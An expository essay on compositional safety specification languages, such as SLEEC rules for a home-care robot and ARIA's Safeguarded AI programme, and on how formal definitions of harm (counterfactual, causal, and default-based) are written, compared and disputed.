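# Writing and validating the basic terms of compositional safety languages

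## How a compositional safety language works and what it takes as given

A compositional safety language is a formal language for stating what a machine may and may not do, in which the meaning of a long statement follows from the meanings of its parts and how they are joined. Engineers use such languages when a good test record is not enough. They describe acceptable behaviour precisely enough for a computer to search a design for any departure from it. Programmers have checked compilers and operating-system kernels this way for years. Researchers now want to do the same for care robots, power grids and AI agents, where the statements contain words like "harm", "consent" and "emergency".

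A *specification* is a precise statement of which behaviours or outcomes of a system are acceptable. Its smallest pieces are *atoms*, such as "the user consents". *Operators* are the rules for building larger specifications out of smaller ones, such as "and", "unless" and "within four minutes". Logicians understand the operators well, but the atoms come from outside the language. Somebody has to decide what counts as consent, write the decision down in a form a machine can evaluate, and check that the result matches what people wanted.

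### The rules of a care robot

SLEEC is one of the more readable languages of this kind, named for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that its rules express. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on a mobile robot from the ALMI project, which has an arm and helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. The robot fetches ingredients for a pasta dish, gives reminders about the cooking steps, and calls for help after a fall or in a fire. Its designers worked out these tasks with prospective users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

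SLEEC rules share one shape:

> when *trigger* and *guard* then *response* within *time limit*, unless *exception* then *other response*

The guard, the time limit and the whole "unless" clause are optional. An author can stack several "unless" clauses. If more than one exception holds, the outermost of them takes effect. If the author gave that exception no response, the rule lapses.

ALMI's rule R1 covers meals:

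> when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

The capital letters matter. MealTime, InformUser and RemindLater are *events*, things that happen at an instant. A system timer issues MealTime, and the robot issues the other two. The small initial of userOccupied marks it as a *measure*, a condition whose current value the robot can look up whenever a rule calls for it. Here the condition is that the user is busy with something personal that nobody should interrupt. Rule R2 is shorter and covers fire:

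> when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes

Between them the two rules contain six atoms, five events and one measure. Everything else in them is operator.

An *interpretation* assigns a meaning to each atom, which determines the meaning of every specification built from those atoms. For example, given a minute-by-minute record of an afternoon in the flat, an interpretation marks the minutes at which SmokeDetectorAlarm and CallEmergencySupport each happen. R2 is true of that afternoon if a call follows each alarm within two minutes, and false otherwise.

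Checking a design means doing this for every afternoon that could happen, which requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The SLEEC tools use a narrower model that covers the robot's control logic. Engineers draw this logic in RoboChart, a diagrammatic modelling language, and a program called a model checker searches its possible runs for one that breaks a rule. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the search found a run in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. The robot was slow to abandon the errand and called for help five clock ticks after the fall, but the rule allowed only four.

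### One meaning for every composite

Philosophers of language have long studied the property that makes such a language compositional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the meaning of the whole. Szabó (2008) adds in *The Case for Compositionality* that everyone reads the principle with a tacit "that's all" clause, meaning that nothing else contributes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives examples of what this excludes, such as the speaker's intentions and earlier remarks in the conversation. Philosophers still dispute whether English satisfies the principle. Most formal languages do, which Szabó finds unsurprising because compositionality makes proofs about them much easier.

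The logician Richard Montague put the principle into a formula in 1970:

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

F is a grammar rule that builds one expression out of k smaller ones. The function m assigns meanings to expressions, and G is an operation on meanings that corresponds to F. Applying G to the meanings of the smaller expressions gives the meaning of the larger one.

Propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and" and "or", is the simplest place to see this at work. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate untimed SLEEC rules into it. Their running example comes from a nursing home. When the user asks, the robot opens the curtains, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Write *a* for "the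 user asks", *d* for "the user is dressed" and *h* for "the user is highly distressed". Write *o*, *n* and *s* for the robot's obligations to open the curtains, to leave them closed, and to explain. With a double negation removed, the rule becomes

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

Operators such as "unless" also need definitions. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" suggests that she stays away if she is in Rome, but doesn't strictly imply it, since one can add "though if she is in Rome she may join remotely" without contradiction. Troquard and colleagues therefore define "φ unless ψ" as "if not ψ, then φ", and add a separate "if ψ, then χ" when the rule names an alternative. This definition works for rules about curtains, meals and every other subject, but "highly distressed" still has to be defined.

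The grammar of propositional logic has three clauses. An atom is a formula. If φ is a formula, so is ¬φ. If φ and ψ are formulas, so is φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ"). The remaining operators are abbreviations. An interpretation v gives each atom the value true or false. It extends to all formulas by making ¬φ true exactly when φ is false, and φ ∨ ψ true exactly when at least one of φ and ψ is true.

There is only one such extension. Suppose two people extend the same v using the rules for "not" and "or". They agree on the atoms. If they agree on φ and ψ, they also agree on ¬φ and φ ∨ ψ, whose values depend only on those of φ and ψ. Every formula is built from atoms in finitely many such steps, so they agree on every formula. The curtain rule has six atoms, so it has 2⁶ = 64 interpretations. Each one fixes the rule's truth value; 46 make it true and 18 make it false.

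True and false capture little of what a phrase like "the user is highly distressed" means. A better candidate for its meaning is the set of possible situations in which it holds, roughly what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called its intension. The same argument applies. "Not" now gives the situations outside a set, "or" gives the situations in either of two sets, and choosing a set for each atom still determines exactly one set for every formula.

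Systems made of connected components need a richer grammar than formulas offer, and many researchers take theirs from category theory. A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows combine into one if the first ends where the second starts, the grouping of a chain of arrows makes no difference, and every object has an arrow that changes nothing. Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023), in *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, show how to build a category from a *signature*. A signature lists generating objects, which act as types of wire, and generating operations, which act as boxes with typed wires going in and out. An author makes larger diagrams by plugging boxes into each other, placing them side by side and crossing wires. Diagrams with the same wiring count as equal. The resulting category is the *free symmetric monoidal category* on the signature.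 "Monoidal" refers to placing things side by side, "symmetric" refers to crossing wires, and "free" means that diagrams are equal only if they have the same wiring.

A *functor* is a structure-preserving map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects, arrows to arrows, and a composite of arrows to the composite of their images. *A Diagrammatic Algebra for Program Logics* (2024) states the unique-extension property in these terms. The meanings can come from any strict symmetric monoidal category, where "strict" means that regrouping makes no difference. Each interpretation of the signature in that category extends to exactly one functor that also preserves side-by-side placement and crossings. *String Diagrams for Closed Symmetric Monoidal Categories* (2025) contains a proof for a richer class of languages, in which a process can take other processes as inputs. As before, specifying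 where the generators go is enough, because any other functor that extends the same interpretation must agree with the first on the generators and the built-in pieces, and therefore on everything.

In a toy example, the signature has three types of wire, Air, Signal and Line, and two boxes, *sense* from Air to Signal and *dial* from Signal to Line. Each box is interpreted as a table of probabilities. If there is smoke, *sense* produces a signal with probability 0.95. If there is a signal, *dial* gets a call through with probability 0.98, and if there is no signal, there is no call. When the boxes are connected, the probability of a call given smoke is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. Someone has to supply the first two probabilities, and composition then determines the third.

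The operators add no information about what the atoms mean. Any assignment of meanings to the atoms can be extended to the compound terms, so the operators do not exclude any assignment. "Harm" could stand for injuries, lost money or an arbitrary set of events, and "harm or distress" would still have a well-defined meaning. Because the extension is unique, the meanings of the atoms are all the operators need to determine the meaning of every compound term.

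### Exchanging "harm" and "benefit"

Consider a small rule set for a robot arm:

- harm → stop
- benefit ∧ ¬harm → proceed
- ¬(stop ∧ proceed)

Three rules govern the arm. It stops if an action would do harm, proceeds if the action would do good and no harm, and never both stops and proceeds. The first and third rules imply harm → ¬proceed, which means the arm does not go ahead with a harmful action.

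If we exchange the words "harm" and "benefit" wherever they occur, the new rules require the arm to stop when an action would bring benefit, and to proceed when it would cause harm and no benefit. The derivation is still valid line by line, but now ends with benefit → ¬proceed. The same holds for every derivation, because a formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is a premise or follows from earlier lines by a rule such as "from A and A → B, infer B". These rules mention operators but no particular atoms, so exchanging two atoms throughout a correct proof gives another correct proof, and exchanging them again recovers the original.

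The same argument works with interpretations. Let σ be the exchange, and for any interpretation v, let v′ be v with the values of "harm" and "benefit" swapped. Then v makes the exchanged formula σ(φ) true exactly when v′ makes φ true. In Troquard and colleagues' definition, a set of formulas entails φ if every interpretation that makes the whole set true also makes φ true. As v ranges over all interpretations, so does v′, so the old rules entail φ exactly when the new rules entail σ(φ). The exchange also preserves consistency and any conflict or redundancy among the rules.

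Swapping two words in the language is harmless if the sensors and training data behind each word move with it, because only the spelling changes. If the sensors and training data stay where they are, the swap makes the robot dangerous, and nothing in the formal rules distinguishes the two cases.

Better tools help only partly. LEGOS-SLEEC, one of the SLEEC checkers, accepts a list of "concerns", undesirable behaviours that the rules must prevent, and reports any that the rules allow. A person who exchanged the two words in the rules but forgot to do so in the concerns might well get a warning. But that warning would depend on a second human statement about harm, and exchanging the words there too would remove it.

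McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made the corresponding complaint about AI programs, calling the offending labels "wishful mnemonics". In the central passage, which Mitchell (2021) reproduces in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, McDermott criticises programmers for labelling their programs and data structures with words like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which may mislead many people, above all the programmer. He suggested calling the main loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded that it implements some part of understanding. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes the mistake as naming an identifier after what one would like the program to do. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks. Researchers name a test after the skill they hope it measures, and a model's high score then leads to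 headlines such as "computers are getting better than humans at reading".

McDermott's remedy of replacing meaningful names with arbitrary symbols can also be applied to safety rules. R2 becomes "when G0034 then G0035 within 2 minutes". A model checker can do everything with this version that it could do with the original, but a human reader can no longer tell whether it is a good rule. With the original, the reader inferred the fire, the smoke and the frightened user from the names.

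Authors can help narrow down what an atom means by writing axioms that relate it to other atoms. Suppose a domain has ten kinds of outcome, and the language must specify which are harms and which are benefits. Each kind may be a harm, a benefit, both or neither, so with no axioms there are 4¹⁰ interpretations, or about a million. The axiom "nothing is both a harm and a benefit" leaves 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Adding "every fracture is a harm", where "fracture" already has a fixed meaning as one of the ten kinds, leaves 19,683. This last axiom also breaks the symmetry between "harm" and "benefit", because swapping the two words turns it into "every fracture is a benefit", which anyone who knows what a fracture is can see is wrong.

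Axioms can rule out bad interpretations, but they rarely leave only one. There are still 19,683 ways to interpret "harm" here. Each further axiom of this sort divides that number by three, so to leave only one interpretation, the author has to classify all ten kinds by hand, using other words that also need to be given meanings. The problem is worse for infinite domains, because the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem implies that a countable set of first-order axioms that fits one infinite structure also fits structures of every infinite size.

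### Name, definition and detector

The word "atom" covers three separate things. The *name* is the label that appears in the rules. The *definition* is the condition that the label should express. The *detector* is the procedure that the running system uses to decide whether the condition holds.

SmokeDetectorAlarm illustrates all three without raising a moral question. The name is a string of characters. The detector, in a typical home, is a sensor on the ceiling, a threshold and a radio message to the robot. The definition could be either "the device on the ceiling is sounding" or "there is a dangerous fire in the flat". If burnt toast sets off the device, the first definition means that R2 is triggered correctly, and the robot calls the emergency services within two minutes as specified. Under the second definition, the same toast produces a false alarm. If the battery is flat during a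 dangerous fire, the atom is true under the second definition, but the robot doesn't detect it. The difference matters in practice to ALMI's engineers because the robot works beside a pot of boiling pasta.

Each gap between layers needs a different repair. If the detector misses fires that meet the definition, an engineer can measure the error rate and buy a better sensor. If the definition is wrong, a better sensor only detects the wrong thing more reliably. If the name suggests more than the definition contains, the people who approve the rules may approve a definition they never read.

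SLEEC deliberately keeps detectors largely out of the rules. Calinescu and colleagues note that a rule triggered by high temperature does not require the robot to have a built-in thermometer, since it may get the information some other way. Engineers tie the atoms to particular sensors or to the outcomes of dialogue only in the implementation stage. An example of the latter is humanAssents, a measure in ALMI's rule about calling for help after a fall. This separation is good engineering because it lets a team replace a sensor without rewriting the rules. However, a design can pass its formal check before anyone has established how good its detectors are.

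### ARIA's modelling and specification language

The main current attempt to build a general language of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. It aims to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical software and physical infrastructure. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the second version of the programme thesis, which assigns the language to a strand called TA1.1. By then ARIA had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools, partly because frontier AI had advanced faster than predicted in the first version.

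SLEEC has a handful of operators and one style of rule. TA1.1 is much more ambitious. It aims for a common substrate in which engineers can express and combine many existing modelling languages, including differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and hybrid automata. A power grid mixes continuous physics with discrete switching, random weather and perhaps a neural network controller, and Ammann argues that settling on any single existing formalism would limit the applications too early. The substrate should handle infinite and continuous state spaces, as well as both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. Ammann's "bet" is that categorical diagrams can provide this substrate, because circuits, syntax trees and Petri nets are all collections of objects related under definite rules.

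The language has to express world models, specifications, certificates and neural networks. World models describe how a system behaves. Specifications define which behaviours are acceptable, using claims about probability and time and comparisons with what would otherwise have happened. Certificates are evidence that a system meets its specification, in a form that a small program can check. A classical example is a barrier function, a numerical function of the system's state that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. The language has to represent neural networks because many of the systems' controllers will contain them.

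According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the TA1.1 teams should produce a single "dissertation-length definition" covering both syntax and formal semantics. Ammann adds to this composition operators, a data format that supports version control, and a library of results about which properties carry over from components to the whole. She compares the project in its most ambitious form to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of the SQL database language. The page lists twenty-two funded projects. Zanasi leads one on string diagrams for probabilistic processes, Calinescu one on stochastic modelling and verification, and Matteo Capucci one on a theory of specification languages. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Whether one substrate can host all these formalisms is still a research question.

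Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing. Even if it can, the language would supply only the probability, the bound, and the comparison, each of which is a serious piece of mathematics. "Harmful outcome" would still be an atom. An engineer might replace it with "a blackout of more than an hour" for a power grid, but no such replacement is readily available for a care robot or a general-purpose AI agent.

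### The authoring bottleneck

A finished guarantee has the form "in world model W, system S satisfies specification φ". *Verification* establishes that this statement is true. *Validation* checks whether φ means what people intended. By the unique-extension property, once the operators are settled, the meaning of φ depends on what the atoms mean and how the author of φ combined them, so much of validation consists of checking these two things. The *authoring bottleneck* is the limit placed on a verified system by the human work of writing and validating its atoms.

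For most of the history of formal methods this was a secondary worry, because proofs took so much work. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a small verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attack by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. She also notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. AI is changing that. An AI agent can search for a certificate by any method, and nobody has to trust the agent, because a small checker accepts or rejects the result.

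Suppose a team spends 90 days on proofs and 10 days on atoms. If proofs took a hundredth of the time, the total would fall from 100 days to 10.9, and atoms would take up 92 per cent of it. Speeding up proofs any further would save less than a day.

If the checker is sound, a reviewer doesn't have to read the proof, which may run to millions of lines, or trust the prover's competence or honesty. The reviewer still has to judge what the checker takes as given: its own axioms, the world model, the specification, and the link between the model and the real machine. Ammann says that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she wants people to audit these. ARIA funds separate work to help them do so.

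Compositionality makes it more important to define atoms well, because a single definition, such as that of "harm", can be reused in thousands of specifications without further work. A mistake in the definition carries over to every specification that uses it, and the proofs built on it can all be correct despite the mistake.

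## Harm as an atomic specification

Nearly every safety rule needs the word "harm". To use it as an atom, an author has to decide what to compare an outcome with and whose scale to measure the difference on, even for an injury as easy to recognise as a broken arm. Philosophers have argued about both questions since the 1980s. In 2022, two groups of computer scientists turned their preferred answers into formulas and then criticised each other's.

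### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*: an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Joel Feinberg defended an influential version in 1986. *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* (Hanna, 2015) puts this in terms of possible worlds, so that an event harms a person if she fares better in the most similar world where it doesn't happen. The account appeals to engineers because a computer can run a world model with and without an action and compare the results. It also covers harms that a list of injuries would miss. In an example from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, although owning half a jackpot is not a bad state.

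The counterfactual account has trouble with *pre-emption*, where one cause brings about a bad outcome before another can. In a case by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on this account the heart attack did him no harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives a military version. A drone must choose whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. Refugees live in one, and the rebels in the other are about to kill them all. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died either way, but few people would conclude that the drone did them no harm.

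Failures to benefit cause the opposite problem. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman's decision is a harm under this account. A rule against harm would then require a robot to give every gift it could afford.

Now take a surgeon who removes a gangrenous leg and saves the patient's life. Following Bradley, Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, distinguishes *overall* harm, which sets an event's good effects against its bad ones, from *pro tanto* harm, which requires only some harmful feature. The amputation is no overall harm, because without it the patient would be dead. It is a pro tanto harm, because she has lost a leg. An author has to choose. If "harm" means pro tanto harm, the rule "harm → stop" stops every operation and every injection. If it means overall harm compared with no surgery, the rule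 permits an amputation above the knee where one below the knee would have done, since the patient still ends up better off than dead. (Whether she agreed to the operation is a matter for another atom, consent.)

Matthew Hanser avoids the comparison with death by treating harm as an event, the loss of some quantity of a basic good such as the use of a leg. Richens and colleagues object that this account only establishes that somebody has suffered a harm, not what caused it, so it cannot distinguish deaths caused by doctors from deaths caused by diseases.

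The *non-identity problem* is harder still. A woman learns that a child she conceives now will have a serious illness, while a child she conceives in a few months will not. She conceives now, and the child has a difficult life that is still worth living. A later conception would have produced a different child, so this child is no worse off because of her choice, yet many people feel that she did wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, Derek Parfit, James Woodward and Gregory Kavka made the problem well known in the early 1980s. The entry extends it to environmental policy, because a responsible policy and a reckless one will very probably lead to entirely different people being born. An AI system that plans energy use over a century would face the same problem. If it ran its world model once for each policy, the people in one run wouldn't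 exist in the other, so it couldn't compare how the same person fares in each.

Some philosophers therefore give up comparison. On the *non-comparative account*, to harm someone is to cause her to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability. This handles the sick child. But Rabenberg thinks a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars suffers a small harm without being badly off, as does a genius left with average intelligence by a brain injury. Rabenberg also imagines a clumsy magician who replaces a patient's torn-off arm with one that aches and often falls asleep. The magician has caused the patient to be in a bad state, but nobody would accuse him of harming her. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, combines the comparative and non-comparative accounts, so that a person suffers harm if she is either worse off or badly off. This covers the billionaire, but it still counts the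 patient with the aching arm as suffering harm.

Bradley concluded in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg ask whether the counterfactual account or its main causal rival is true and answer "Probably neither". Power grid engineers can follow Bradley's advice and specify limits on blackouts instead of harm. The two formal definitions are meant to work for doctors, cars and household assistants as well.

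### Actual causation and a default utility

Both definitions use *structural causal models*. Such a model lists variables and gives each one an equation that computes its value from its direct causes. Some background facts come from outside the model. Setting one variable by hand and recomputing everything downstream of it shows what would have happened if that variable had taken the chosen value.

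Beckers and colleagues begin with a definition of causation based on Halpern's earlier work. Action x rather than alternative x′ causes outcome o rather than o′ under three conditions:

- AC1: x and o both actually happened.
- AC2: there is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding them at their actual values and changing x to x′ produces o′.
- AC3: x contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would meet the other conditions.

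They then add a utility function u, which scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and a *default utility* d, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. Action x harms a person if, for some alternative x′:

- H1: u(o) < d. The actual outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: x rather than x′ causes o rather than some outcome o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

The action *strictly* harms her if one more condition holds for the same alternative:

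- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what x′ would have led to with nothing held fixed.

AC2 handles the Batman case if the model has one variable for death by heart attack and another for death by cannonball, where the cannonball kills him only if his heart is still beating. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have died either way. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, and AC2 allows that fact to be held fixed. With it fixed, Batman would have lived without the heart attack. If the default is that he is alive, H1 and H2 both hold, so the heart attack harmed him.

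Under H1, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect any, so the default utility is that of having none, and his outcome does not fall below it. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought his caddy Robin new clubs at the start of every season, the default would be higher and keeping them would harm Robin. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The two tipping cases have the same causal model and utilities and differ only in the default d.

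H3 covers cases where the alternative was worse. An autonomous car on the motorway is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver, Bob. Suppose this outcome scores 0.5, a collision 0 and no injury 1. If we hold fixed the fact that no collision took place, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered into the fence. H1 and H2 therefore hold with a default of 1, and the car harmed him. If we do not hold that fact fixed, he would have hit the stationary car and scored 0, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes "alert the driver" as a third option, and Bob is right that he would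 have avoided the obstacle, the car strictly harmed him.

The amputation has the same structure. If the model includes a variable for whether the infection spreads, and that variable is held at its actual value of "no", then without the operation the patient is alive with both legs. With two healthy legs as the default, the surgeon harmed her, though not strictly. If the model omits that variable, the only alternative to surgery is death, so H2 fails and the same operation is not a harm.

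### Expected loss against a default action

Richens and colleagues use a default action where Beckers and colleagues use a default utility. Let a be the action, x the context, y the actual outcome and ā the default action. The harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have produced. For each of these, take its probability in light of what actually happened, and multiply it by the utility the person lost. The "max" sets the loss to zero wherever the default would have been no better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities exchanged. Averaging h over the outcomes that a might produce gives its expected harm before anyone acts.

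Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of a minus that of ā. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm if the extra benefit is even slightly larger. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion".

In the main example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Survival rates alone therefore give no reason to prefer either treatment.

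The model gives each patient three independent traits. Half are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2. Survival has utility 1 and death 0, so expected harm is the probability that a patient dies under the chosen action and would have lived under the default. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who would recover untreated also recovers with it. Treatment 2 kills patients who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1, and this difference offsets the harm, so the two survival rates are equal.

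These figures depend on the default. If treatment 1 is already the standard, treatment 2 harms patients who are allergic and whom treatment 1 would have saved, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The same model yields the expected harm of each action against each default:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
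| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

The two treatments are equally harmful when each is compared with the other. A harm-averse doctor who takes the clinic's current treatment as the default will keep using it, whichever it is.

The 0.1 also leaves out cases of pre-emption. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in every hundred, but ten of them would have died of the disease anyway, so only the other ten count as harmed. The ten who would have died anyway are in Batman's position. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, all 20 count as harmed if the model has separate variables for death by allergy and death by disease, with survival as the default. A regulator reading "expected harm below 15 per cent" would need to know which definition the author had used.

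Richens and colleagues prove that penalising bad or uncertain outcomes more heavily can't, in general, replace counterfactual reasoning. For any objective that depends only on context, action and outcome, provided that outcomes matter enough to the user, the world can change so that maximising the objective leads to needless harm, meaning that another action would have offered at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Retraining in the changed world doesn't help. In their example, an AI assistant manages an $80 investment for Alice, whose return averages $100 and varies widely. The assistant may multiply the investment by up to twenty, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however the designer sets the penalty, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large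 enough. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return.

In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trials, the dose with the largest average effect is 19.3 milligrams a day. With the harm penalty λ set to 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 milligrams. Lower doses can remove 90 per cent of the expected harm while reducing the treatment's effect by 2 per cent.

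### The dispute between the two groups

Beckers and colleagues object that the formula can never count the default action as harmful. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original complaint. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula compares the prescription with itself and returns zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and implies no moral approval. To determine whether the drug hurt the patient, the baseline should be no drug, and then the harm is positive.

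The reply is fair for a person who asks one question at a time, but an atom keeps the same definition in every specification that uses it. It would be safer to make the default an explicit argument of "harm", as in "harm compared with no treatment", so that everyone who uses the term has to specify the default.

The two groups also disagree about pre-emption. Richens and colleagues handle it with a *path-specific* version of their formula, which ignores effects along chosen routes through the model. If Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, an analyst blocks the route from Alice's theft to Eve's decision, and the formula then classes Alice's theft as harmful. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has explained how to choose the routes, so a modeller can adjust them until the answer looks right. Richens and colleagues reply that analysts of causal effects make the same choice all the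 time. They also show that the choice can't be avoided, using two stories with identical causal models. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is about to torture him to death. Most people would blame Alice for the theft but not for the shot.

Their own counterexamples concern AC2, which allows the analyst to hold almost anything fixed. In one, a soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the analyst holds fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagines a rescue attempt, the soldier lives. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him, although no attempt could have saved him. H3 doesn't rule this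 out, since the soldier dies either way and the two utilities are equal.

The default utility can also hide a harm. If Alice steals money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount, Bob is back at his default, so H1 fails and the theft is harmless under the definition. Raising the default fixes this only if it rises with the amount stolen. The quantitative version of the definition covers every alternative action, so even treatment 1 counts as harmful, because some patients who die on it would have survived on treatment 2. Checking the conditions is also computationally intractable in general. The aripiprazole model already has a continuous range of doses, although Beckers and colleagues expect real models of harm to have few variables.

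The Richens formula is more convenient for a specification that has to bound risk in advance, because it produces a number and makes the default explicit. The definition from Beckers and colleagues is better suited to an inquiry after an accident, when the facts are known but the parties dispute the cause. Neither group has refuted the other. Nearly every counterexample on either side stops being convincing if someone chooses a different default or changes the model.

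### Harm that no trial can measure

"Harm" in the counterfactual sense can't be detected the way smoke can, because nobody can observe what would have happened. A trial of treatment 2 can establish that half of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated ones survive, but not whether the allergic patients are the robust ones. The expected harm is 0 if none of them are and 0.2 if all of them are, and the trial results would be the same in both cases. The figure of 0.1 comes from assuming that the traits are independent.

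Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, add that counting the people a treatment harms can lead a doctor to switch treatments in a circle. They rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1, death, to 6, a cure without side-effects. In their invented example, one-sixth of untreated patients die and the rest keep a latent infection, ranked 4. Strong antibiotics leave half of patients with a highly resistant infection, ranked 2, and cure the other half with side-effects, ranked 5. Weak antibiotics leave five-sixths with a less resistant infection, ranked 3, and cure one-sixth without side-effects. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever the new option helps at least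 as many patients as it harms would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer *interventionist* harm, which compares average utilities. It requires no guess about individual patients and always gives a consistent ranking, but that ranking depends heavily on the utility scale, even among scales that keep the outcomes in the same order from worst to best. If the ranks themselves are used as utilities, all three options average 3.5. If the outcomes are scored 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they are scored 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses.

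Their criticism applies mainly to definitions that count harmed people without measuring how badly each was harmed. The Richens formula weights each loss by its size. If the default is fixed, the formula gives every treatment a single score, so treatments can't be ranked in a circle. In the tuberculosis story, however, the default changes with every new standard of care.

### What the author still has to choose

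The definitions assume a utility function, which somebody has to supply. Richens and colleagues use the preferences of the person affected, whom they call the user. Beckers and colleagues also allow other people's points of view. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, for example, the parent's view of what is good for the child may be the right one to use. Philosophers often want a definition of harm to stay neutral between theories of well-being, and Rabenberg accepts this as a reasonable requirement. De Villiers-Botha, in *Harm*, argues that the counterfactual account only appears neutral. A formal specification can't even appear neutral, because it has to state how a bruise compares with an hour of boredom, and people asked to score such things disagree. When several people are affected, whoever writes the specification also needs a way to combine their losses. Beckers and colleagues doubt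 that a probability-weighted sum is always right.

Choosing a default can lead to a legal dispute. In one example, a hospital's AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family's default is a human diagnosis, while the hospital's is what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is the best policy available.

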